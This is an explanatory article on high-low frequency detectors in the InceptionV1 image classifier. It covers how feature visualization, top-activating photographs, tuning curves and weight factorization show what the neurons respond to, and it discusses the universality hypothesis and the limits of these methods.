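# High-Low Frequency Detectors: An Unexpected Feature That Recurs in Early Vision

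## What high-low frequency detectors are and why their recurrence matters

High-low frequency detectors are artificial neurons in the early layers of image-recognition networks. They respond when one side of a small image region holds fine detail and the other side is smooth or blurred. Researchers at OpenAI described them in 2020 after unexpectedly finding them in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They then found similar neurons in other networks. Since then, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) has reported a parallel in mice, whose visual cortex contains neurons that favour fine texture in one part of their field of view and a coarser pattern in the other. If networks and brains both develop this feature without anyone designing it, the cause may be the visual world they learn from.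 The strength of the evidence for this depends on what the neurons do, where they appear and what else could explain the resemblance.

### An image classifier and its neurons

InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, is a convolutional neural network, a program that passes an image through a stack of layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the previous layer's output. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it for the 2014 ImageNet image recognition contest and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a score for each of 1,000 categories, including some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. It has 22 layers with adjustable parameters.

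Those adjustable numbers are the weights. A neuron in a convolutional layer has a small window of weights, which the network slides across the output of the previous layer. At each position the network multiplies the values inside the window by the weights, adds up the products and replaces any negative total with zero. For inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, …, the neuron's activation is

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

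where b is a constant that the network also learns. An input with a positive weight excites the neuron and an input with a negative weight inhibits it. Because the weights stay the same at every position, one neuron produces a whole map of activations, with high values wherever its pattern occurs in the image. Engineers call such a map a channel. Most of the detectors' story takes place in a layer with the label mixed3a, which has 256 channels on a grid of 28 by 28 positions. "A neuron" in this literature means one of those 256 channels, and not one of the roughly 200,000 separate values that the layer computes for each image.

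Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce the network's errors on a very large number of labelled photographs. Szegedy and colleagues contrast Inception, which learns all of its filters this way, with an earlier model inspired by the visual cortex of primates. The designers of that model fixed some of its filters in advance as Gabor filters, which are small striped patches that respond to edges and bars at a given angle. Nobody wrote any detectors into Inception, so whatever its neurons respond to is a result of the photographs, the task, the layout of the network and the training procedure.

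A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In the first layer, it is seven pixels wide. It grows with depth because each later neuron combines the outputs of several earlier ones at neighbouring positions, and because the network shrinks its maps along the way. Mixed3a lies about a third of the way through the network. Based on the window sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list, a mixed3a neuron with a three-by-three window has a receptive field 43 pixels wide, about a fifth of the image's width. That is enough for a piece of an outline or a sample of texture but far too little for most whole objects, so the neurons in this layer are correspondingly simple. Edges and colour contrasts dominate the first layers, while detectors for things like dog heads appear much later.

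### Spatial frequency

In a photograph of a bird in sharp focus with a hedge some metres behind it, the brightness across the bird's breast alternates between light and dark every few pixels, as one barb of a feather gives way to the next. This rapid variation is called high spatial frequency. The lens has blurred the hedge into soft patches of green where the brightness changes only gradually, so the hedge has low spatial frequency.

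Spatial frequency is the number of repetitions per unit of distance. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels have a frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel, ten times that of stripes that repeat every 40 pixels. Real surfaces are rarely so regular. Any patch of a photograph mixes many frequencies, so "high" and "low" describe where most of the variation lies.

The bird's outline separates the two regions, but the feathers and the hedge may have the same average brightness and much the same colour. A neuron that compares the average light on its left and right would then detect little difference. A high-low frequency detector would still respond, because it compares the amount of fine detail on each side. It also has a preferred orientation and a polarity, meaning that the fine detail must lie on a particular side. One detector might fire along the bird's left flank, where the hedge is on the left and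 the feathers are on the right, and another with the opposite polarity might fire along its right flank.

The example also suggests why a classifier might benefit from such neurons. A camera focuses at one distance, so a jump in sharpness often marks where a nearby object ends and the background begins. The OpenAI researchers saw these neurons as one of several rules of thumb for finding object boundaries.

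### Fifteen neurons that nobody was looking for

InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a team to go through one at a time. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued for studying single neurons and even single weights, much as biologists began to study cells once they had microscopes. Most interpretability research at the time instead sought a simple account of a whole network's behaviour. The basic unit in *Zoom In* is the feature, a property of the input that a neuron or a direction in a layer's activations (a weighted mix of several neurons) responds to. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

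The group began with the first five convolutional layers, which hold 1,056 neurons. For each neuron, they looked at artificial images that excite it, the photographs that excite it most, and its connections to the layers on either side. They then grouped neurons that seemed to do the same job into families. The grouping was partly a matter of judgement, and some neurons got months of study while many got a few minutes. Chris Olah was the first to notice the high-low frequency detectors, and Ludwig Schubert analysed them in detail. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) counted fifteen in mixed3a, about 6 per cent of the layer. The detectors prefer different orientations, which together cover the full circle.

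Many of the other features found in these layers had precedents in research on animal vision. In work that won a Nobel prize in 1981, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed animals light and dark bars on a screen while recording from single cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process input from the eyes. The review article *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus* recounts that most of the cells responded only to bars at a preferred angle in a particular region of the visual field. According to *How mice see* (2026), a University of Göttingen press release on the mouse study, the textbook picture that grew out of this research has two main types of cell: simple cells, which respond only to an edge at one exact position, and complex cells, which respond to an edge of the right orientation anywhere in their receptive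 field. Both respond to differences in brightness. Anyone who knew this work would have expected edge detectors in an artificial network, and by 2020 researchers took it for granted that the first layer of a vision model learns Gabor filters.

Curve detectors were nearly as easy to foresee. A network with edge detectors can combine short edges into a curve, and curves are obviously useful to later layers for recognising round things. According to *Curve Detectors*, a companion article from the same project, published work on vision models had contained hints of them since 2013. Brains have them too. *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* describes small patches of macaque cortex that consist almost entirely of curve-selective neurons.

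Schubert and colleagues wrote that high-low frequency detectors were "not a feature that we would have expected a priori to find". The neurons confused Olah and colleagues at first, though in hindsight they found them simple and elegant. They also saw the discovery as a small success for the hope that networks might teach people new concepts, because the detectors were "a natural, useful visual feature that we didn't anticipate in advance". The detectors are also a counterexample to the suspicion that studying a network neuron by neuron works only for features a person would have guessed anyway.

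These are one research group's recollections of its own surprise, written after the discovery. They are good evidence that the group was not looking for the feature, but weaker evidence that the feature was unforeseeable. *Zoom In* itself hints that it could have been foreseen, since it reports that some neuroscientists who had talked with the group thought high-low frequency detectors might well exist in brains.

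### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* makes three claims about neural networks: that they consist of features, that weights connect the features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The third claim is the universality hypothesis. Olah and colleagues called all three deliberately speculative, and recalled that Theodor Schwann had made three claims about living cells in 1839, of which two survived and the third was badly wrong. Earlier work had shown that separately trained networks can develop highly correlated neurons, but correlated neurons can still represent different features. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, will often fire on the same photographs. Stronger evidence would require carefully describing particular features and then showing that they form in many models, with the same pattern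 of weights between them. In 2020 the group had seen a couple of low-level features, including high-low frequency detectors, in several networks, and described this evidence as "anecdotal". If the hypothesis holds in its strong form, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features and apply what they learn from one network to the next, but if it is mostly false, they have to start again with each new model. Olah and colleagues also said they would be impressed if a feature were discovered first in artificial networks and only afterwards in a brain.

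### Why one network is not enough

A close study of InceptionV1 alone could never decide the matter, partly because of a general weakness in explanations of neural networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) describe this weakness with a term from statistics, non-identifiability. Under a fixed set of standards for a valid explanation, an explanation is identifiable if only one candidate meets them, and non-identifiable if several incompatible candidates meet them equally well.

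A tiny network that computes XOR, the logical function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, shows how bad this can get. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for researchers to check every possible circuit inside it. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit allowed, on average, about 536 different readings of which neuron acted as which logic gate. The problem was worse in larger networks, and none of the networks they trained had exactly one valid reading. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of readings, which gives some hope for networks that have more to do.

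Recent work suggests that circuits are non-unique in language models too, not only in toy networks. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) overwrote groups of twelve neurons in three small pretrained models to switch the models' preferred answer, for example from "Scar" to "Simba" in a riddle about *The Lion King*. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two non-overlapping subsets of the twelve were each enough to switch the answer, judging by the models' scores for the two answers. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) documents non-uniqueness in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters but interprets it more mildly, arguing that the circuits have different parts but are functionally interchangeable.

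The problem affects some claims about high-low frequency detectors much more than others. An experimenter can use suitable images to test directly whether a neuron fires at a change of spatial frequency. It is harder to infer from a single example what the neuron contributes to the network, and especially why training produced it. The random starting weights might have happened to favour it, or the cause could lie in some peculiarity of InceptionV1's architecture or in the many photographs with blurred backgrounds in its training set.

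Or the observer may be mistaken. People who sort a thousand neurons into families by eye will find some families that don't exist, and even a controlled experiment can mislead. In another of Yavuz's tests, a model answered questions about capital cities. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. This doesn't show that the twelve carried knowledge about the particular capital, because their activations hardly varied between questions, and replacing those activations with the ones from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing.

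Recurrence, the appearance of the same feature in separately trained networks or in a network and a brain, makes accidental explanations less plausible. A lucky set of starting weights in InceptionV1 cannot explain why the same neurons appear in a network that started from different weights, and a quirk of its architecture cannot explain why they appear in a network with a different architecture. Recurrence therefore makes convergence, the view that the task or the visual world leads different learners to the same feature, more plausible. It does not establish convergence, since networks trained on the same photographs may share a feature because of those photographs, and an observer who has learned to see a pattern in one network may see it too readily in the next.

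The evidence on these points comes first from InceptionV1, where researchers have studied the images that make the neurons fire and the weights that connect them to earlier and later layers. Further evidence comes from other trained networks, which researchers have compared by eye and with automatic methods, and from recordings of the visual cortex of mice. Older research on human and animal vision is relevant to the separate question of how unexpected the feature was.

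## Evidence from images: what makes the neurons fire

The claim that a neuron is a high-low frequency detector predicts which images will raise its activation, and anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can test the prediction by running images through the model. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports such tests on the neurons in mixed3a. Schubert and colleagues used images generated by computer to excite a neuron as strongly as possible, photographs from the training set, and simple patterns they drew themselves. The results agree, but some of the methods provide stronger evidence than others, and later researchers have criticized the computer-generated images most.

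### Images optimised from noise

Feature visualization turns training round: the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The program starts with random noise, works out for every pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels a little in that direction, and repeats. In the notation of *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), each step is

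x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

where x is the image, f the neuron's activation and η the size of the step. The process heads for a local maximum, an image that no small change improves. A quite different image might excite the neuron more.

The images for the mixed3a detectors all have fine detail on one side and are smooth on the other, but the direction of the change differs from neuron to neuron. The detailed side contains only greens and magentas, which Schubert and colleagues tentatively attribute to a slight colour preference in the earlier neurons that feed the detectors.

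A single optimised image can mislead, because a neuron may have several triggers and the optimisation may find only one. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Schubert, set out the version of the method that much of this research uses. It gives an example from the layer mixed4a. The optimised image for one neuron had eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers produced several images that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but all had fur. The photographs that excited the neuron even included one of a spoon with a furlike colour and texture.

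To get the different images, the researchers added a diversity term to the quantity that the optimisation maximises. For each image they computed a table G, whose entry for channels i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(x, y) · aⱼ(x, y)

where a is a channel's activation and the sum runs over all positions (x, y) in the layer. The entry is high when both channels respond strongly in the same places. The diversity term is minus the cosine similarity of two images' tables, added up over every pair of images, so a batch scores better the less its tables resemble each other. Since the sum ignores position, the table records which textures an image contains and not where they are.

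When pushed to differ from one another, the images for one detector, neuron 136, took on different patterns, but all of them kept the frequency contrast. Schubert and colleagues were "reasonably confident" that any other trigger would have left some sign. In a deeper layer, the same method did reveal that a neuron that responds to two kinds of animal face also responds to car bodies. But it searches only for very strong responses, so it could easily miss a weaker second trigger. Pushing the images to differ can also add details unrelated to the neuron, such as the stray eyes mentioned in *Feature Visualization*.

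High-low frequency detectors are hard to study with this method because the method itself affects fine detail. Without constraints, the optimisation covers its images with fine, meaningless noise, which seems to come partly from the operations that shrink the network's maps. Researchers suppress the noise by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, by blurring the image at each step, or by shifting and rotating it slightly so that only robust patterns survive. Penalties and blurring also weaken genuine fine detail. Fine texture in an optimised image is therefore poor evidence on its own that a neuron responds to fine texture. The asymmetry is much better evidence, because neither the noise nor the remedies would confine the detail to one side, let alone to a different side for each neuron.

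### How far to trust an optimised image

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* argues that, since the process starts from noise, every pixel that changed did so because the change made the neuron fire more, and "this establishes a causal link!" That claim is a little too strong, because the diversity term and the noise suppression also change pixels.

If images optimised to excite a neuron reveal what causes it to fire, people who have studied them should be able to predict how the neuron responds when part of a photograph is covered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They showed 323 people, recruited online, two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a channel of InceptionV1. A plain square covered a different part of each copy, and participants had to pick the copy that still excited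 the channel more. Those who had nine optimised images to refer to were right about 67 per cent of the time. Those who had photographs instead did equally well, and those who had no reference images were right 60 per cent of the time. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63 per cent.

The test was coarse for neurons that respond to such small areas. The squares were 90 pixels wide, twice the width of a mixed3a neuron's receptive field, and the researchers averaged each channel's activation over the whole photograph. Still, the result shows that "causal link" can mean two different things. The optimised image as a whole does make the neuron fire, since the program produced it to do that. But on this evidence, looking at the image helps a person only slightly in identifying what makes the neuron fire.

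An optimised image can even be unrelated to what a neuron does with photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) by building a circuit of six units into InceptionV1. One unit classified each input as a photograph or an optimised image, and switched the circuit's output between two existing neurons accordingly. The output unit responded to feathers in photographs, but feature visualization of the same unit produced a doughnut. Rewiring the entire last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In ResNet-50, the researchers made all 512 channels of one layer yield nearly identical optimised images with no loss of accuracy. This second method works because optimised images excite neurons far more strongly than photographs do. Extra units can stay inactive for every photograph and dominate the output only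 when activation exceeds the range that photographs produce.

These demonstrations prove only that such a mismatch is possible, because nobody had tampered with the copy of InceptionV1 in which the OpenAI researchers found the detectors. Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They optimised images for the units in the last layer, each of which stands for a category, and compared the activations with those that photographs produce. In the first two thirds of the network, which includes mixed3a, the activations for an optimised image were no closer to those for photographs of its category than the activations for unrelated photographs were. But Geirhos and colleagues accept that an image optimised for the last layer may differ from photographs in its low-level features. An image optimised for a mixed3a neuron passes through only three earlier convolutional layers, which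 leaves less room for it to activate the neuron by a route that photographs don't use. The experiment is a reason for caution about the detectors' images, though it did not test images optimised for early layers.

Geirhos and colleagues proved a theoretical result that applies to every layer. For neural networks in general, even if someone knows which inputs maximise and minimise a function and its values at both, no method of predicting its other values is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint. The researchers recommend using feature visualization to explore a network and advise against using it to confirm a hypothesis. The optimised images of high-low frequency detectors are sound evidence in that exploratory role, since they suggested a pattern that other methods could then check. The theorem poses the same problem for a collection of top-scoring photographs if those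 are the only evidence. It does not apply to tuning curves, which measure responses at many points between the extremes.

Neuroscientists use the same technique to make stimuli for mouse neurons, so its reliability matters beyond artificial networks. *VITAL* (2025), which proposes a newer version, reports that good images are still hard to obtain for modern architectures such as large ResNets. It also warns against treating high activation as a sign of importance. In one of its examples, one neuron fired at an animal's ears and another at the background, but only the ears mattered to the later neuron under study. The warning also applies to tests with photographs and drawn patterns, which measure only activation, so finding out what the network does with a response requires examining its weights.

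### The photographs that excite the neurons most

To check whether the neurons fire at the same thing in real photographs as in optimised images, Schubert and colleagues searched ImageNet, InceptionV1's training set, for the places that excited the detectors most. For neuron 136, these included the metal lattice of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head and the rubber dots on a ThinkPad's pointing stick. In such pictures, a sharp, textured object stands in front of a blurred background. But the search also found the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, and the text of a watermark.

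The metal and the screen belong to the same object, and the watermark is not part of the scene. The neuron still responded because one side of the crop had more fine detail than the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* concludes that these neurons are "not the same as boundary detectors". An object boundary in the scene often produces a change of spatial frequency in the picture, but that change can also occur without one. The watermark is the clearer example, because the metal and the screen do meet at a boundary between two surfaces.

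An object boundary can also occur with hardly any change of frequency, such as where two smooth, evenly lit objects of different colours touch. An edge or colour detector should fire there, but a high-low frequency detector should not. The photographs that activate a neuron most strongly cannot confirm this, because they exclude the cases where it doesn't fire.

Photographs are better than optimised images at helping people predict what excites a channel. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed ten participants images that strongly excited or strongly inhibited a channel of InceptionV1, then asked them which of two new photographs would excite it. Over 45 channels, participants were right 82 per cent of the time with optimised images and 92 per cent with photographs; guessing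 would give 50 per cent. A second experiment with 23 people reproduced the advantage and found no significant difference between experts and lay participants.

Mixed3a, one of the layers in this study, seemed slightly harder than most with both kinds of image. For one of its channels, the photographs contrasted horizontal with vertical stripes, while the lines in the optimised images seemed to run in random directions. The difficulty may arise partly because the researchers optimised for the average of a whole channel. In a layer with such small receptive fields, this fills the image with a tiling of small patterns, as the appendix to *Feature Visualization* explains. An image optimised for the neuron at a single position, with fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, is probably easier to read. Borowski and colleagues did not study high-low frequency detectors as a group,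 so their percentages indicate how well the method works in general rather than for these neurons.

The result also concerns extreme responses, for both the photographs and the optimised images. The strongly activating photographs, including those participants had to judge, came from roughly the top 110 of 50,000. A neuron might respond at 70 per cent of its maximum to something quite different, and neither the optimised images nor the top photographs would reveal it. Borowski and colleagues found that the optimised images usually produced activations about ten times higher than the photographs did, which puts these images even further outside a neuron's usual range. When the researchers stopped the optimisation early to match the photographs' activations, the images hardly resembled anything meaningful.

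Researchers can solve this problem with photographs if they include ones that activate the neuron moderately, as well as those that activate it most. Olah and colleagues did so for curve detectors, and found that moderate responses mostly came from imperfect curves or from curves at a slightly wrong angle. They wrote that the same methods could, with some adjustment, be used on high-low frequency detectors. The published crops for neuron 136, however, show only what activates it most strongly in real pictures, so they can't be used to determine what activates it moderately.

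Photographs are also hard to interpret because many things change at once. Entezari and Bair (2019) had this problem in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, a study of responses to blur in AlexNet, an older image classifier. For each neuron in an early layer, they searched more than 36 million image patches for the ten that excited it most and the ten that suppressed it most. One neuron preferred a blurred or blank area at the lower left and texture at the upper right. The reverse arrangement suppressed it, a useful check that preferred images alone cannot provide. But the preferred patches also tended to run from light to dark in the same direction, so brightness may have contributed. Entezari and Bair also found it hard to tell a preference for blur from a preference for blank areas. The InceptionV1 crops raise similar doubts, since a hummingbird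 differs from its background in colour and brightness as well as in sharpness.

### Synthetic patterns and tuning curves

Synthetic images let experimenters control what varies. A tuning curve, a standard tool in neuroscience, plots a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar. Schubert and colleagues generated images with a fine pattern in one half and a coarse pattern in the other, then rotated the arrangement. They also varied the ratio between the two spatial frequencies, because they did not know in advance how large a difference the neurons needed. Varying the ratio also shows whether a neuron prefers the same angle at different ratios.

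Each of the fifteen neurons responded clearly to a limited range of orientations, and together the ranges covered all 360 degrees. Detectors for a plain line would need to cover only 180 degrees, because a line looks the same after half a turn. Half a turn of a high-low pattern swaps its high- and low-frequency sides, so the family needs detectors for both arrangements. As a pattern turns, one detector stops responding and another starts, a property of the family called rotational equivariance.

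The neurons respond to the same contrast at angles that together cover the full circle, which is also evidence that the family is real. Sorting neurons by eye would be unlikely to produce such a group by accident. The OpenAI researchers also identified four larger-scale versions in mixed4a, two layers later, but the published tests concern the neurons in mixed3a.

The patterns contain no objects, so the responses to them confirm that a change of frequency is enough to excite the detectors without an object boundary. Using these patterns also avoids most of the objections to the other methods. They are not produced by optimisation, which can introduce noise or push activations far beyond their normal range. Nobody has to guess what an image means, and the measurements include weak and moderate responses as well as strong ones.

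Tuning curves cannot reveal a response to something the experimenter never thought to vary. For example, Entezari and Bair first tested AlexNet with 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur. By their strict criterion, seven of the 256 neurons in the second layer preferred blur, and only one of those responded to a boundary between blurred and sharp regions. When they instead judged all 256 neurons by the image patches that excited and suppressed them, they counted 36 that mainly preferred such a boundary and another 16 for which it was a secondary preference. The first test missed most of these neurons because blurring a whole shape raises the neuron's response on one side of the receptive field and lowers it on the other.

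Schubert and colleagues avoided this trap by giving the two sides of their patterns different frequencies, but they knew to do so because the neurons' responses to other images had already suggested it. Simple stimuli may also cover only part of a neuron's response range. Entezari and Bair found that in AlexNet's second layer, even the neurons with little sensitivity to colour had responses to the shapes that averaged only about a third of their maximum response to photographs. A clear peak in a tuning curve therefore shows that frequency contrast at a certain angle excites a neuron, but not that it accounts for most of the neuron's activity on photographs. Testing that would require photographs from the whole range of activations, including the many that barely excite the neuron.

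## Evidence from weights: how the detectors are built and how they mark object boundaries

Tests with images show what excites a high-low frequency detector, but not how the network compares fine with coarse texture or what it does with the result. Entezari and Bair's study of AlexNet left both questions open. For InceptionV1, researchers have looked for the answers in the weights, which they can read exactly. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues point out in *Visualizing Weights* (2021) that neuroscientists lack this advantage, because a map of the connections in a brain records which neurons connect, but not how strongly, or whether one excites or inhibits the other.

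The weights are hard to interpret. A detector takes input from each of the 192 channels in conv2d2, the layer just before mixed3a, at a three-by-three grid of neighbouring positions, which makes 1,728 weights. A weight means little unless you know what the input neuron responds to, and that knowledge comes from the same kinds of image tests as before. Evidence from the weights is therefore not fully independent of evidence from images. It does add a constraint, because an account of what a detector responds to must now fit what is known about its inputs and about the neurons that use its output.

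### Two ways to build an oriented detector

Every high-low frequency detector has a preferred orientation, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* considers two circuits that could produce it. In the first, the inputs already have an orientation. If some conv2d2 neurons responded to a change from fine to coarse texture at a particular angle, a mixed3a neuron could copy one of them or combine several into a larger, more precise version. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors roughly this way, from smaller curve detectors in an earlier layer. In the second circuit, the inputs respond to fine or coarse texture at any angle, and their spatial arrangement produces the orientation. For example, fine-texture neurons might excite the detector on the left and coarse-texture neurons on the right.

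These circuits would need different weights. In a detector for a vertical boundary, the weights from an input neuron that already responds to vertical boundaries should form a positive stripe down the middle of the window, where the boundary runs. The weights from an input neuron that responds to fine texture at any angle should instead be positive on one side of the window and negative on the other. Detectors for different angles need different input neurons if the inputs are oriented, but all fifteen can share the same non-oriented inputs, with the layout of the weights rotated to match each detector's angle.

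Most of the weights from conv2d2 to the detector mixed3a 110 fall into two groups. Some input neurons excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, and others do the reverse. The other detectors have the same two-sided weights at other angles. One group of input neurons responds to generally fine textures and the other to generally coarse ones. Schubert and colleagues were surprised to find that the same two groups recur across the detectors, as they would if the inputs were non-oriented.

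*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how the circuit for curves differs from the one for high-low frequency detectors. Earlier curve detectors excite a later one that has the same orientation and inhibit one that has the opposite orientation. From one curve detector to the next, the important inputs change and the layout of their weights rotates, whereas for high-low frequency detectors only the layout rotates.

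Each column of a detector's weights also has a 1-2-1 pattern that reminded Schubert and colleagues of the Sobel filter, a standard image-processing tool for finding edges. A Sobel filter for vertical edges adds up the brightness on one side, counting the middle row double, and subtracts the same sum for the other side. A high-low frequency detector compares the two sides in a similar way, but by texture instead of brightness.

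One input neuron, conv2d2 181, fits the pattern less neatly. It is one of a handful of conv2d2 neurons that respond to different textures on their two sides, so it could give the detector mixed3a 70 an oriented input. If the detector used that orientation, the weights between them would form the positive stripe. Instead they resemble the two-sided weights of the fine-texture neurons, with perhaps a slight positive bias overall. Schubert and colleagues suggest that conv2d2 181 may respond more strongly to fine patterns than to coarse ones, and that the detector uses it for that reason. The bias leaves room for a small contribution from the neuron's orientation, but the weights are much closer to those of a circuit with non-oriented inputs.

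High-low frequency detectors are simple to build. If a convolutional network has neurons for fine and coarse texture in one layer, and a window a few positions wide in the next, it can build the whole family by arranging the same inputs at different angles. This simplicity helps explain why separate networks might all learn the feature. It also means their shared convolutional design could be part of the reason, along with the training photographs and the task.

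### Splitting the weights into two factors

To check that the two groups are real, Schubert and colleagues used a form of non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers by a sum of a few simple products. Here the table holds W(n, x, y, c), the weight to detector n from input channel c at position (x, y) in the window. With two factors, the approximation is

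W(n, x, y, c) ≈ S₁(n, x, y) · C₁(c) + S₂(n, x, y) · C₂(c), with C₁(c) ≥ 0 and C₂(c) ≥ 0

Each channel factor C describes a group of input neurons by how much each channel contributes to it. The matching spatial factor S shows where that group excites or inhibits each detector. A program searches for the values that bring the right-hand side as close as possible to the real weights.

Ordinary non-negative factorization allows no negative numbers. The OpenAI researchers used a one-sided version that restricts only the channel factors, so a neuron's share in a group is never negative. The other factors can be negative because a group may excite a detector in one place and inhibit it in another.

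For the six detectors whose factors the article displays, the approximation replaces 10,368 weights with 492 numbers, 108 for the spatial factors and 384 for the channel factors. *Visualizing Weights* mentions high-low frequency detectors as a prominent example of a family whose weights a few factors can explain, but neither article quantifies how closely the approximation fits.

Schubert and colleagues call the two channel factors the HF-factor and the LF-factor. The HF-factor consists mainly of neurons that respond to fine texture, and the LF-factor of neurons that respond to coarse texture. The five largest shares are 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55 in the HF-factor, and 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36 and 0.34 in the LF-factor. The shares fall off gradually, so neither factor is just a single neuron. The HF-factor's larger numbers do not by themselves make it more influential, because doubling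 a channel factor and halving its spatial factor leaves the product unchanged. A second factorization, against the still earlier layer conv2d1, also yielded a high-frequency and a low-frequency group.

Images optimised to excite the HF-factor show a generic fine texture, and those for the LF-factor show a generic coarse one. But each factor might respond to one particular pattern and not to fine or coarse texture in general, so the researchers also measured the factors' responses to synthetic patterns with a single frequency. They varied the angle of the patterns, and the wavelength from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it. The HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones, and both mostly ignored the angle. Some effect of angle was to be expected, because the patterns consisted of two perpendicular sets of waves and so did not look the same at every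 angle. The HF-factor also responds slightly to bright greens and magentas, the colours in the detectors' optimised images.

These measurements are stronger evidence than the split itself, which the method partly dictates. When shares can't be negative, input neurons with opposite layouts can't belong to the same factor, so any detector that some neurons excite in the same places where others inhibit it needs at least two factors. But the method doesn't require one group to respond to fine texture at any angle and the other to coarse texture at any angle.

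The layouts of the two factors are nearly symmetric. Where the HF-factor excites a detector, the LF-factor inhibits it about equally, and vice versa. With suitable scaling, S₂ is therefore close to −S₁, and the formula shrinks to

W(n, x, y, c) ≈ S(n, x, y) · (C_HF(c) − C_LF(c))

From each position, the detector effectively receives the amount of fine texture minus the amount of coarse texture. The spatial factor S determines where it adds this difference and where it subtracts it.

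InceptionV1's architecture may make the factors look unusually tidy. In the original design by Szegedy and colleagues, the detectors do not receive the 192 channels of conv2d2 directly. To save computation, the network first mixes them into 96 channels, separately at each position, and only then applies the three-by-three window. Engineers call this narrow stage a bottleneck. Researchers who study the connection from conv2d2 to the detectors usually multiply the two stages together:

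W(n, x, y, c) = Σ V(n, x, y, m) · B(m, c)

where B holds the mixing weights, V holds the weights of the window, and the sum runs over the 96 intermediate channels m. The result is called the expanded weights, and these are the weights in the factorization above. They leave out an operation between the two stages, in which the network replaces negative values with zero.

The product already looks like a factorization, with B as the channel factors and V as the spatial factors. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be part of why the HF-factor and LF-factor came out so clearly. It is unlikely to be the whole reason, because 96 intermediate channels leave room for many more than two groups, and the researchers recovered similar factors from networks without this bottleneck.

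### A toy calculation

A toy example with invented numbers shows how the arrangement works. It has only two positions, left and right. At each one, H stands for the activity of the high-frequency group and L for the activity of the low-frequency group. A detector that prefers fine texture on the left computes

response = max(0, (H − L) on the left − (H − L) on the right)

Suppose the left side has H = 0.9 and L = 0.1, and the right side has H = 0.2 and L = 0.8. Then H − L is 0.8 on the left and −0.6 on the right, so the response is 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4. The table gives the results for this image and four others.

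| Toy image | Left H, L | Right H, L | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine on the left, coarse on the right | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Mirror image | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0 |
| Fine texture everywhere | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0 |
| Fine above, coarse below | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0 |
| Fine on the left, blank on the right | 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0.8 |

The mirror image gives −1.4, which the last step turns into zero. Uniform texture gives zero however fine it is, because the two sides cancel. A horizontal boundary also gives zero, because the left and right sides contain the same mixture of fine and coarse texture. A detector for that boundary would need the same weights rotated by 90 degrees.

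The toy model's response to blank areas is relevant to Entezari and Bair's difficulty in distinguishing a preference for blur from a preference for blank areas. Coarse texture on the right excites the toy model's detector, but a blank area there has no effect. If InceptionV1 works the same way, its detectors should respond to fine texture beside a blank area, but more strongly to fine texture beside a coarse pattern.

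The calculation works only if H and L measure the amount of texture regardless of where the light and dark parts fall. A fine pattern alternates between light and dark, so the output of a simple striped filter might run 1, −1, 1, −1 across it and add up to zero. When the network replaces the negative values with zero, the same outputs become 1, 0, 1, 0 and add up to 2. A later neuron can compare the totals for two regions only after this step. Vision scientists had already proposed this sequence as the filter–rectify–filter model.

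### From a change of frequency to an object boundary

The high-low frequency detectors contribute to many of the 480 neurons in the next layer, mixed3b, including neurons for bumps, notches, lines and curves. Schubert and colleagues consider boundary detection the detectors' most important use by far. They define object boundary detectors as neurons that respond where one object meets another or where the foreground meets the background.

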